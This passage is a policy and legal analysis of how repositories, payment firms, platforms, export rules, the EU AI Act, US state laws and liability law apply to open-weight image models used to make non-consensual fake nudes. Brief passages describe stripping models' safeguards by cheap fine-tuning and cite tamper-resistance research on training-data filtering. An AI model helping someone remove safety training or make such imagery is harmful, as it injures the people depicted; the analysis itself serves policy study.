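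Civitai's rules covered the pictures on the site, so an uploader could still offer a LoRA of an actress as long as the sample images showed her clothed. Hugging Face's written policy was stricter and banned content published without the consent of the people in it, but the company seems to have relied on complaints to enforce it.

Civitai did much better at keeping out models of children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM, and the researchers found no models on either site designed for photorealistic images of minors. So a repository can enforce a rule when it checks uploads itself. Banning the busiest uploaders might also help, as the study suggests, because one account had posted 975 of the "Celebrity" models, although nearly half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one.

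### How payment companies changed Civitai

Civitai removed its models of real people in May 2025, mainly under pressure from payment companies. It had already banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes, and stopped people earning money from content that used real people's likenesses, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These smaller concessions weren't enough, and the site lost card payments from 23 May, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. Users could no longer buy Buzz, the site's currency for generating images.

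Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated the day before, announced that the company was removing every model and image of a real person, including innocent ones. The company said this was required to continue talks with "specialist payment partners". It also cited new AI laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

A payment company can refuse to serve a merchant under their contract without a court order, a statute or access to any prompts. It can therefore act quickly and powerfully, but only against a business that needs card payments.

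Civitai gave uploaders a short period before the models disappeared, and users copied them in that time. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an archiving effort, organised on the chat service Discord, that put over 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Many other users moved their models to a rival site, Tensor.Art, 404 Media (2025) found. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that by July Tensor.Art was also restricting models of celebrities, under the same pressure.

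The removal may have made most of the models harder for a casual user to find. If Civitai had about 34,400 such models in December 2024, the 5,000 on Hugging Face were roughly one in seven, and most may never have reappeared on a large public site. The comparison is rough, because Civitai's collection was still growing until the ban and nobody can count copies on private drives. The ban also made some models harder for investigators to track because, as Mai and colleagues point out, the signals researchers use disappear when models move to file-sharing sites, private forums or messaging channels.

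### Is a model file illegal content?

Civitai acted to keep its payment partners. A repository that doesn't care about card payments might still have to remove a model under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has a procedure called notice and action. It would work like this for the colleague's LoRA:

1. She sends the repository an electronic notice with the file's exact address and an explanation of why it is illegal. She normally also gives her name and email address.
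2. The repository assesses the notice. Until then, the Act generally protects it from liability for a user's illegal file that it didn't know about.
3. If a careful company could see from the notice that the file is illegal, without a detailed legal examination, the notice counts as knowledge. The repository must then act quickly or risk losing its protection.
4. If it removes the file, it must normally give the uploader its reasons.

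The Act prevents governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users upload, so a lot depends on somebody sending a notice. The colleague can't send one if she doesn't know the LoRA exists.

Under the Act, illegal content is any information that breaks EU law or a member state's law, either by itself or in relation to an activity. A model file is information, so it can be illegal content even though it isn't a picture. But the notice has to identify a law that the file breaks, and a general image model usually doesn't break one.

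The colleague has a better argument. Somebody trained the LoRA on her photographs to reproduce her face and published it without her consent. The European Data Protection Board, the EU's group of national privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model designed to provide personal data about the people in its training data isn't anonymous. On that reasoning, the LoRA contains her personal data, and publishing it probably breaks EU privacy law. A repository could reply that reaching this conclusion takes a detailed legal examination, which the Act doesn't require of it. That reply would be weaker if the file's description mentioned nudes.

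The UK's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content, which can include model repositories. It requires them to assess the risk of illegal material, take proportionate steps to prevent it, and remove it once they know about it. Mai and colleagues note that the regulator, Ofcom, treats data that someone can convert into a photograph as equivalent to the photograph. This approach, like the similar American guidance, doesn't suit models well. The new generator offences are a simpler route. Supplying a LoRA made for fake nudes may itself be a crime, in which case a regulator wouldn't need to argue that the file is a picture.

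In July 2025 Civitai blocked visitors from the UK because it didn't think it could meet the Act's requirements. British users can bypass the block with a VPN, which makes their computer appear to be in another country.

### California's duty on model-hosting sites

From 1 January 2027, California will regulate repositories directly. AB 853, a 2025 amendment to the state's AI Transparency Act, defines a "GenAI hosting platform" as a website or app that lets Californians download a generative AI system's source code or weights. The definition has no minimum size and covers free downloads. These platforms must not "knowingly make available" a system that doesn't place the disclosures the Act requires, according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025).

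Hosting sites could fill part of the gap left by the state's licensing rules. When somebody strips the hidden mark from an image model and reposts it under a throwaway name, the original developer has nobody to send a notice to. The hosting site can act without knowing who the uploader is. If a journalist emails it the link with evidence that the mark is gone, the site has the knowledge the law requires and can delete the file.

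Hosting platforms face the Act's penalty of $5,000 per violation, but AB 853 leaves them off the list of companies for which each day counts as a separate violation. If each unmarked model counts as one violation, a site that knowingly keeps 40 of them could owe $200,000, no matter how long they stay up. A court might count differently, since the text doesn't define a violation. SB 1000 has since changed the Act, so a site should check the current wording before January.

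It is unclear whether the duty covers a LoRA, which may not be a "system" because it can't generate anything without a base model, or what happens to the many older image models that never had a mark. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)* describes the bill as barring sites from offering any system unless it adds disclosures that are permanent or difficult to remove. On that reading, if a repository knows that a popular model from 2022 adds no mark, it would have to stop offering the model to Californians, including the illustrators and students who use it lawfully. Consumer Reports supported the bill, and the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, opposed it.

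### Inference hosts and app stores

A person who doesn't want to run a model themselves can pay an inference host to run it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act against misuse. This is plausible because a host may see the prompts and can refuse a request before generating an image.

Companies that host models can restrict what users generate, but one host's refusal is of limited use if a competitor will take the work. Civitai relied on another company, OctoML, to run the models behind its image generator. After a 404 Media investigation, both companies introduced new controls, and Civitai began blocking prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. Users complained about the filter on sexual content. Within days, Civitai posted that it had found "a new potential inference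 partner" and that such images might return the next day, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*.

A developer's licence can also affect a host more than a private user. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, banned sexually explicit uses of its models from 31 July 2025. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the company was removing Stability AI's core models from its online generator on 30 July to comply. People who had already downloaded those models could still use them at home.

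App stores have similar power over apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported finding 55 nudification apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store, and Apple removed 28 of them. The stores review each app before listing it, but many apps still got through. A reviewer may see only an innocuous photo editor, and the developer can change what its servers do after approval. On an ordinary PC, people can also install programs without a store.

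EU regulators may soon have a more direct rule. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported in May that amendments to the EU AI Act ban nudifier apps from December 2026, though readers should check the scope and date in the official text.

### Cloud companies and home computers

Large models need computers that few people own, so some policymakers want cloud companies to identify the people who rent them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, including those who come through resellers. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

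A year later President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. A 2021 order on identity checks is still in effect, but the department doesn't appear to have finalized its proposed rule. So American cloud companies still mostly decide for themselves how closely to check customers.

Commerce did issue a narrower warning in January 2025. It told cloud companies to watch for one situation, in which they train an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and hand over the weights (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The warning doesn't require anyone to identify every customer.

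Even a strict identity rule would miss home users, because many models fit on hardware that anyone can buy. The memory a model's weights take up is roughly the number of parameters times the size of each. A parameter takes two bytes at 16 bits and half a byte when compressed to 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware for the 4-bit version |
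|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 (images) | 12 billion | 24 GB | 6 GB | Gaming PC |
| gpt-oss-20b (text) | 21 billion | 42 GB | About 11 GB | Gaming PC or good laptop |
| gpt-oss-120b (text) | 117 billion | 234 GB | About 59 GB | One data-centre GPU, or a very well-equipped workstation |
| Kimi K2 (text) | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | Several data-centre GPUs |

Running a model takes some more memory than this, which is why OpenAI says gpt-oss-20b requires 16 GB. Making a LoRA isn't much harder. Hawkins and colleagues cite tutorials that need 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and about 15 minutes.

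Identity checks could therefore help against somebody who needs a trillion-parameter model to look for new software flaws, but they would do almost nothing to stop the two men with a LoRA of their colleague. Even if the two men had rented a GPU, the 2024 proposal would have covered them only if they were foreign customers.

Identity checks by shops would probably do little. Gaming graphics cards have millions of lawful buyers, and many are resold second-hand. The seller also wouldn't know which model a buyer planned to run.

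### Taking down the pictures

Once the second man posts a picture on a forum, its operators can see and delete it without knowing which model made it. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires a platform to let people request the removal of an intimate image and to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator, began enforcing this on 19 May 2026.

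If the colleague sends a valid request at 9 a.m. on Monday, the platform must remove the picture by 9 a.m. on Wednesday. It must also make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. A cropped repost isn't identical, so she may have to send another request.

The duty covers services that "primarily" provide a forum for content from users. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that this probably includes messaging and gaming platforms as well as social media, but that it is unclear how broadly the FTC will define a "service". A repository might qualify, but the Act requires the removal of intimate images, and a LoRA isn't one. The colleague could get a fake nude removed from the LoRA's page while the LoRA itself stayed available.

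The FTC wrote to 15 large companies in May, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the duty. It then sent warning letters to 12 nudification websites that apparently had no way for victims to request removal. Each violation can cost up to $53,088, so a platform that ignored 20 valid requests could owe over $1 million if each counted as a separate violation.

The nudification sites don't fit this law well. If a site returns a picture only to the customer who ordered it, it isn't obviously a forum, and the woman in the picture won't know there is anything to report. The FTC told the sites that its letter was not a formal determination that they had broken the law. It also reminded them of its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which may be easier to apply to these businesses.

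The public record of enforcement so far seems to consist of warnings, with no lawsuit under the removal duty. FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) says the agency is investigating violations, and FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited complaints in late September. Six months is a short time to build a case, and the warning letters may have persuaded some companies to comply. Nobody can tell yet how well the deadline works against a platform that refuses to remove content.

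The Online Safety Act is stricter on platforms because it requires them to reduce the risk before anyone complains. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech, the operator of a nudification site, £50,000 for not having proper age checks to keep children out. That fine did not depend on whether the images were consensual. In January 2026 Ofcom also opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with Grok, which is a much more direct test of the duties on intimate imagery.

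From January 2027, California's AB 853 will require platforms with over 2 million monthly users to look for standard provenance data in the content they distribute and let users inspect it, to help people recognise AI images. Platforms also mustn't knowingly strip the data out. This works for pictures from a hosted generator that adds such data, but if the second man's software never added any, there will be none for users to inspect.

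None of these duties applies to a picture that he never posts.

### Export controls once weights are public

Governments can also try to restrict the models themselves. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic had an immediate effect because the company still controlled access to its weights. Khawam argues that developers of open-weight models lose that control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work only "at the right chokepoints".

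American export rules mostly don't apply to published weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a control, 4E091, on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It left out open-weight models because the rules generally don't cover "published" software and technology. The National Law Review describes one exception, for models built from open weights with further training that exceeds 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever is higher.

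If training the most advanced open model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be a quarter of that, or 5 × 10²⁵. Training a LoRA for 15 minutes on a gaming card takes many orders of magnitude fewer operations.

Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the department doesn't currently enforce even this control, and that open weights haven't been subject to licensing because nobody can practically contain a file after publication.

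The remaining chokepoints are where somebody controls something scarce. A government can restrict a model before its release, or limit the supply of advanced chips and rented computing power to organisations that want to train the next model or serve the current one to millions of people. These measures don't delete a downloaded file or stop someone from running it on a PC they already own.

The same limit applies to the measures under discussion in 2026. In July, Uren expected the Trump administration to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List (*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). American suppliers would then generally need a licence to sell those companies controlled goods. That could slow a developer's future work, but it wouldn't remove the developer's existing models from American computers.

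Beijing was also considering limits on exports of Chinese AI, including open weights, according to Uren. Stopping Chinese companies from publishing their best models would probably do more to limit what home users can run in the future than any American rule about files already online. But the older models would still be good enough to make fake nudes.

Export controls are also a poor fit for private misuse, because they restrict access by foreigners, and everyone involved may live in the United States. Just Security points out that controls on open models do little about misuse at home. They would also force developers to check who was downloading, which would end open access in its present form.

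### Limits on what governments buy

A government has more influence over its own suppliers. The US government, for example, could bar its contractors from using Chinese open-weight models in federal work.

Such a ban would be easier to enforce than most rules on open weights because the government knows who its contractors are and pays them. It can require them to list the models they use, and a contractor that lies can lose its contract and face a fraud claim.

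But the contractor has to know what it is using. If a small company fine-tunes a Chinese model and publishes it under a new name, a buyer may not recognise it. Chae and colleagues found that model pages rarely list in any standard way which other systems shaped a model. A developer who wants federal customers would also have a reason not to disclose that its model is based on a Chinese one.

Procurement rules apply to those seeking federal work, so they have almost no bearing on private misuse, such as making illegal images at home. Banning models by nationality is also a crude way to screen for risk. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would require safety testing for models from any country. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* likewise calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but objects to exempting them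 from requirements to reduce risk. Testing before release at least affects the file that a private user later downloads.

### What these measures cost lawful users

Payment companies impose some of the broadest restrictions and have to explain them the least. Civitai's ban covered a LoRA that an actor had made of himself as well as one made to humiliate a colleague, and the earlier changes also affected drawings of fictional adults. Payment companies have also been inconsistent. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* found that Stripe was processing payments for sites that produced non-consensual AI pornography while refusing to serve lawful sex workers. Neither a sex worker who loses an account nor a woman depicted in the pornography has a regulator to complain to about which customers Stripe accepts.

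Removal duties also lead to mistakes. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform risks a penalty if it keeps a reported picture up, but is protected if it removes a lawful one in good faith. With 48 hours to decide, many platforms will simply delete the picture. The Act doesn't give the person who posted it a way to contest the removal, so someone could use a false request to get rid of an embarrassing news photograph. The Digital Services Act is better designed in this respect, because users normally get reasons for a decision and can challenge it on all but the smallest platforms.

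Laws against tools can also be too broad. In July 2026 xAI sued to block Minnesota's nudification law. Masnick (2026) thinks people should shun nudification apps and their users, but he considers the law badly drafted and clearly unconstitutional. If he is right, victims in Minnesota may lose protection that a narrower law could have preserved.

Requiring every intermediary to search for illegal material would reduce privacy, and in the United States it could also damage prosecutions. Pfefferkorn makes this argument in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025), about a settlement between the FTC and Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, over its failure to block CSAM. A court might exclude what compelled scanning finds, for the same reason that section 2258A doesn't require companies to scan. The headline's claim that accused offenders "will walk free" is too confident, because courts haven't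 yet ruled on such searches. But the risk is real enough that regulators should consider it before ordering more scanning.

Identity checks on cloud customers would fall mostly on people who are doing nothing wrong. A student who rents a GPU for an afternoon to finish a thesis might have to send a copy of their passport to a company that could later leak it. The checks wouldn't apply to someone who trains a LoRA on their own gaming card.

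## What can the law require of developers before they release weights?

A company that trains an image model can't see someone using it on their own computer to make fake nudes. But before it releases the weights, the company decides what the model learns from, how hard its safeguards are to remove, and whether to publish it at all. After release, it can no longer make those choices for every user.

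After releasing a model's weights, a developer may not even be able to ask a website to take the files down. The French company Mistral published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users copy files directly from one another. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from a US Commerce Department agency, notes that BitTorrent's designers built it to evade control by any one party.

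A legislature can impose duties that developers must meet before they release weights. Courts can also make developers pay for harm afterwards, which gives them a reason to be careful before release.

### What the EU requires

Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough test for which models count. Training must have taken more than 10²³ computing operations, and the model must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, requires the provider of such a model to:

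- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need about it;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

A developer could do all of this and still release a dangerous model. The duties that concern danger apply only to models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models available. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add smaller models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers of these models must test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

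A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests, but the European Commission (2025) doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the category. That is clearly right for open weights, since users can remove the safeguards.

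The Act doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model. If a provider completes the assessment and judges the remaining risk acceptable, it can publish the weights the same day. The Commission can disagree later, and since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). For an open-weight model, an order restricting market access could stop only official downloads in the EU.

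Many providers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its suggested safeguards include filtering training data and opening access in stages, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Companies that follow the code also promise to guard their weights against theft, except for models less capable than one the public can already download, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The exception is sensible because a thief would gain little, but it also means that each strong open release reduces the security that other companies owe for their weaker closed models.

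### Who gets the open-source exemption?

Providers of open-source models don't have to write the two sets of documentation, and those outside the EU don't need a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of training content. If the model has systemic risk, neither exemption applies. Recital 104 of the EU AI Act states that an open licence isn't a sufficient reason to excuse such a model from the Act's duties.

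De Gregorio complained in May 2025 that nobody could tell what "open-source" meant here. If the term required developers to publish their training data, hardly any leading open-weight model would qualify. The Commission's guidelines, published two months later, settled part of the question. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but not the training data. The licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model for free.

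Several popular licences fail that test, including those that allow only research use and those that require very large companies to get separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences do. A developer may still sell access to its own hosted copy if the free download remains fully usable. The licence may also include proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights.

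The European Commission also allows developers to verify users before they download a model, as long as the developers don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. So a model can legally count as open-source even if its developer knows who downloaded it. But the licence has to let those people pass on copies, and the check would do little about those copies.

### When does fine-tuning create a new provider?

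Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, that means the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training.

For language models, a standard estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The calculation for a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, goes like this:

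- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.
- One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³.
- Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷.

The fine-tuning uses 500,000 times less compute than the threshold. To reach it, the modifier would need to train on about 5 trillion tokens, far more than any hobbyist would use. If the modifier can't find out how much compute the original training took, the guidelines set the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model at a third of 10²³ floating-point operations. The fine-tuning is still about 70,000 times below that.

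The European Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the test. It wanted to avoid burdening the thousands of people who adapt models for ordinary purposes, and the rule works well for them. But compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Someone could argue that undoing this training significantly changes the model's systemic risk regardless of the compute used, since the one-third figure is only indicative and the guidelines aren't binding. The Commission's FAQ supports the opposite reading, because it describes the figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider.

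The original developer therefore has to consider small modifications in advance. The Commission shifts duties to a large-scale modifier because the original developer can't reasonably foresee what such a change will do. This implies that the developer should foresee cheap and common changes, such as removing a model's refusals. But if the original model has no systemic risk, these rules don't require anyone to assess the danger from such changes.

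### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that includes the developer's later fine-tuning. It has no open-source exemption. The law defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment.

California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue over $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not prohibit any release. Each company writes its own framework, which the state can then enforce, so this law also depends on private terms, although these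 bind the company rather than its users.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That could have stopped some open-weight releases, because a developer can't rely on monitoring or account bans to reduce the risk when people run the model on their own hardware. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

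The next table applies the same compute estimate to four models, the last of which is invented. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, so the formula uses the smaller number.

| Model | Training operations | EU general-purpose (10²³) | EU systemic risk (10²⁵) | California and New York (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |
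| Kimi K2: 32 billion active, 15.5 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Only if the Commission designates it | No |
| 405 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| 500 billion parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kimi K2 was one of the strongest open-weight models when Moonshot released it in 2025, yet by this estimate training it took less than a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption. Models that fit on a gaming PC are further below every threshold except the lowest. Legislators wrote these laws with mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks in mind, so the laws hardly apply to the image models that people use to make fake nudes.

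Two Senate bills from September 2025 would go further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would ban developers from releasing the most advanced systems, explicitly including open-source ones, unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Hawley, would let people sue AI developers under product liability law and treat a deployer who substantially modifies a system as its developer. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by early January 2027. Congress could also override the state laws, as several proposals since 2025 would have done.

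### What about developers abroad?

The EU's rules apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. If a company in Beijing uploads a model to a public repository that Europeans can use, the provider is the company, not the repository. The company may need a representative in the EU to keep the technical documentation for ten years and deal with the authorities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. But a foreign developer doesn't need one if its model is open-source and poses no systemic risk, so the Commission may have nobody in Europe to contact.

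A developer can also clearly exclude the EU in its licence. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, that company becomes the model's provider. This gives regulators somebody to hold responsible for a commercial product, but it doesn't help when a private user in Lyon downloads the model from a mirror.

A foreign developer with European customers has a reason to obey EU law, since it could lose those customers. A fine is much harder to collect from a company that only gives away files and has no office or assets in the EU. The same is true of American state laws. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to accept lawsuits, which would make it easier to start a case but not to collect a judgment.

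A developer's home country could impose its own duties. Özcan and colleagues found that China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models but focus more on matters such as content control and intellectual property than on tests for dangerous behaviour. They also point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In practice, home users can run the best model that any developer anywhere is willing to publish.

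The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, though much of that use is hard to track. The report's foreword compares these models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American phone companies kept buying after a House committee warned about it in 2012. The report recommends, among other things, building a competitive American alternative and finding out which models organisations are running. Both are realistic, partly because neither depends on a foreign developer's cooperation.

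### Is a developer liable for a stranger's crime?

Suppose the colleague sues the developer of the image model in an American court because the man who made the pictures has no money. She argues that the developer was negligent in releasing a model that people could so easily use to make such pictures. She would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury.

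Foreseeability is the easiest part of her case to prove. Any developer releasing an image model in 2026 knows that people fine-tune such models to make fake nudes of women they know. Courts generally ask only whether the type of harm was foreseeable, so it shouldn't matter that the developer didn't know about her or this man.

The man's crime is a bigger obstacle, because courts often hold that someone else's deliberate crime relieves a careless defendant of liability. They make an exception when the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked that crime. A landlord who ignores a broken lock, for example, can be liable for a burglary. The colleague would say that releasing a model with flimsy safeguards is similar, but the developer, unlike a landlord, has no relationship with the victim. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed no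 duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because so many parties stood between the manufacturer and the criminal. The image model may also have passed through several people, including the stranger who made the LoRA.

Whether the developer took reasonable care depends on what precautions it could have taken. American judges sometimes compare the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the harm it would prevent, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Under this test, skipping a precaution is careless when *B* is less than *PL*. In an invented example, filtering sexual images out of the training data costs $200,000 and would prevent 100 fake-nude cases with an average harm of $50,000 each. The benefit is $5 million, so the developer should have filtered. But if 98 of the 100 offenders would have used another model instead, filtering prevents only two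 cases, a benefit of $100,000, and the developer wasn't careless.

Every developer could make that argument by pointing to all the others. The colleague might answer that the forum's pictures came from this model, and that a defendant shouldn't escape liability because somebody else could have done the same damage. It isn't clear how a court would decide. She would have a stronger case against a developer that had skipped an obvious precaution. In 2023 the Stanford researcher David Thiel found suspected child abuse images in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to images that developers had used to train versions of Stable Diffusion. A company that trained on such a collection today without checking it would have little excuse.

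Product liability requires a defect, though it may not require proof of carelessness. The closest precedents concern machines whose owners removed the safety guards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court held that a manufacturer wasn't liable for the design of a moulding machine after the customer had cut a hole in its safety gate. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where a teenager was injured by a meat grinder with no guard, the same court held that a manufacturer can still have a duty to warn people about the danger of removing the guard.

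Removing a model's safeguards looks a lot like removing a machine's guard, so *Robinson* would help the developer. The duty to warn in *Liriano* wouldn't help the colleague much. A warning protects a worker who doesn't know the danger, but the man removed the safeguards because he wanted what they prevented.

Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI, a hosted companion chatbot, to go ahead after a 14-year-old user's suicide. The companies later settled. Character.AI's operator controlled the app throughout, so the case offers little guidance on weights that a stranger has altered.

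California's SB 1047 would have written a form of negligence into statute by requiring developers to take "reasonable care" against critical harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. De Gregorio objects that such standards implicitly favour closed models, because an open-weight developer can't see or control what users do. That is accurate, but the difference in treatment isn't obviously unfair. A developer that gives up control has chosen a riskier way to distribute the same model, and the law could reasonably expect more testing first. De Gregorio proposes a safe harbour that would protect developers from liability if they tested and documented their models properly, which would at least clarify what reasonable care involves.

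### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised product liability directive explicitly counts software as a product, so a software manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't negligent. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, so those claims still depend on each country's own law.

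The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a model as a hobby is therefore not liable under it, even if a company builds the model into a paid app and a defect in the model injures a customer. The customer can claim from the company instead.

Most leading open-weight models come from companies, whose position is less certain. The Directive doesn't exclude software supplied for a price, or in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for more than security or compatibility. As with the AI Act's commercial test, a court could easily decide that giving away weights to attract paying customers is part of a company's business. But the Directive doesn't treat "mere source code" as a product, and a developer might argue that bare weights likewise aren't a product until someone combines them with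 a program, though no court has ruled on this.

If the colleague lived in Germany and the developer were a company that the Directive covers, her claim would face different obstacles from the American one.

| Issue | American negligence or product law | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The man's crime | May break the chain of responsibility | Doesn't reduce the developer's liability if a defect also caused the harm |
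| Altered safeguards | Often protect the manufacturer from a design claim | The developer can argue that the model wasn't defective when released |
| Her injury | Emotional harm alone may be hard to claim for | Covers medically recognised psychological harm |
| Getting evidence | Pre-trial disclosure, once the case survives early challenges | A court can order disclosure if her claim is plausible |

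The argument would be about what counts as the defect. The developer has a defence if the defect is the missing safeguard, because a stranger created it after release. But if the defect is that anyone could remove the safeguard in an afternoon, it existed on the day of release, and the developer couldn't plausibly say that nobody knew about it.

A woman who sues a model's developer over a fake nude under the EU's Product Liability Directive would have to show that the model is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A court considers the foreseeable uses of a product, but the Directive excludes unreasonable misuse, and making fake nudes of a colleague is plainly unreasonable. If every comparable model has the same weakness, a court may also conclude that people can't expect anything better. If the model breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered,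 however, the Directive presumes that it is defective. Specific duties before release would therefore also make it easier to sue afterwards, but few apply to an ordinary image model.

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so if someone hacked a hospital with the help of an open-weight model, the hospital couldn't claim, but a patient injured as a result could try.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim compensation from its importer or authorised representative in the EU. This works for physical products such as toasters, but when a user downloads weights directly from a foreign website, there may be no importer, and a developer covered by the AI Act's open-source exemption may have no authorised representative either.

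### Which safeguards survive release?

A legal duty to take precautions is useful only if some precautions still work after release. Filtering the training data is currently the best-supported precaution. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out text related to biological weapons. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added later, and filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks.

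By the usual formula, the largest of these attacks took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly nine hours on one data-centre GPU doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is a serious obstacle for a casual user but not for a professional team with the right texts. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. The experiment used fairly small models, so it can't show how well filtering works on a model with a trillion parameters.

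Filtering training data probably works best when the missing material is hard to find. Someone who wants to restore a model's expert knowledge of pathogens has to collect the material first, whereas sexual images are easy to find. Stability AI removed most of them from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, but many users stayed with the older version, and anyone could fine-tune the new one on pictures from the internet.

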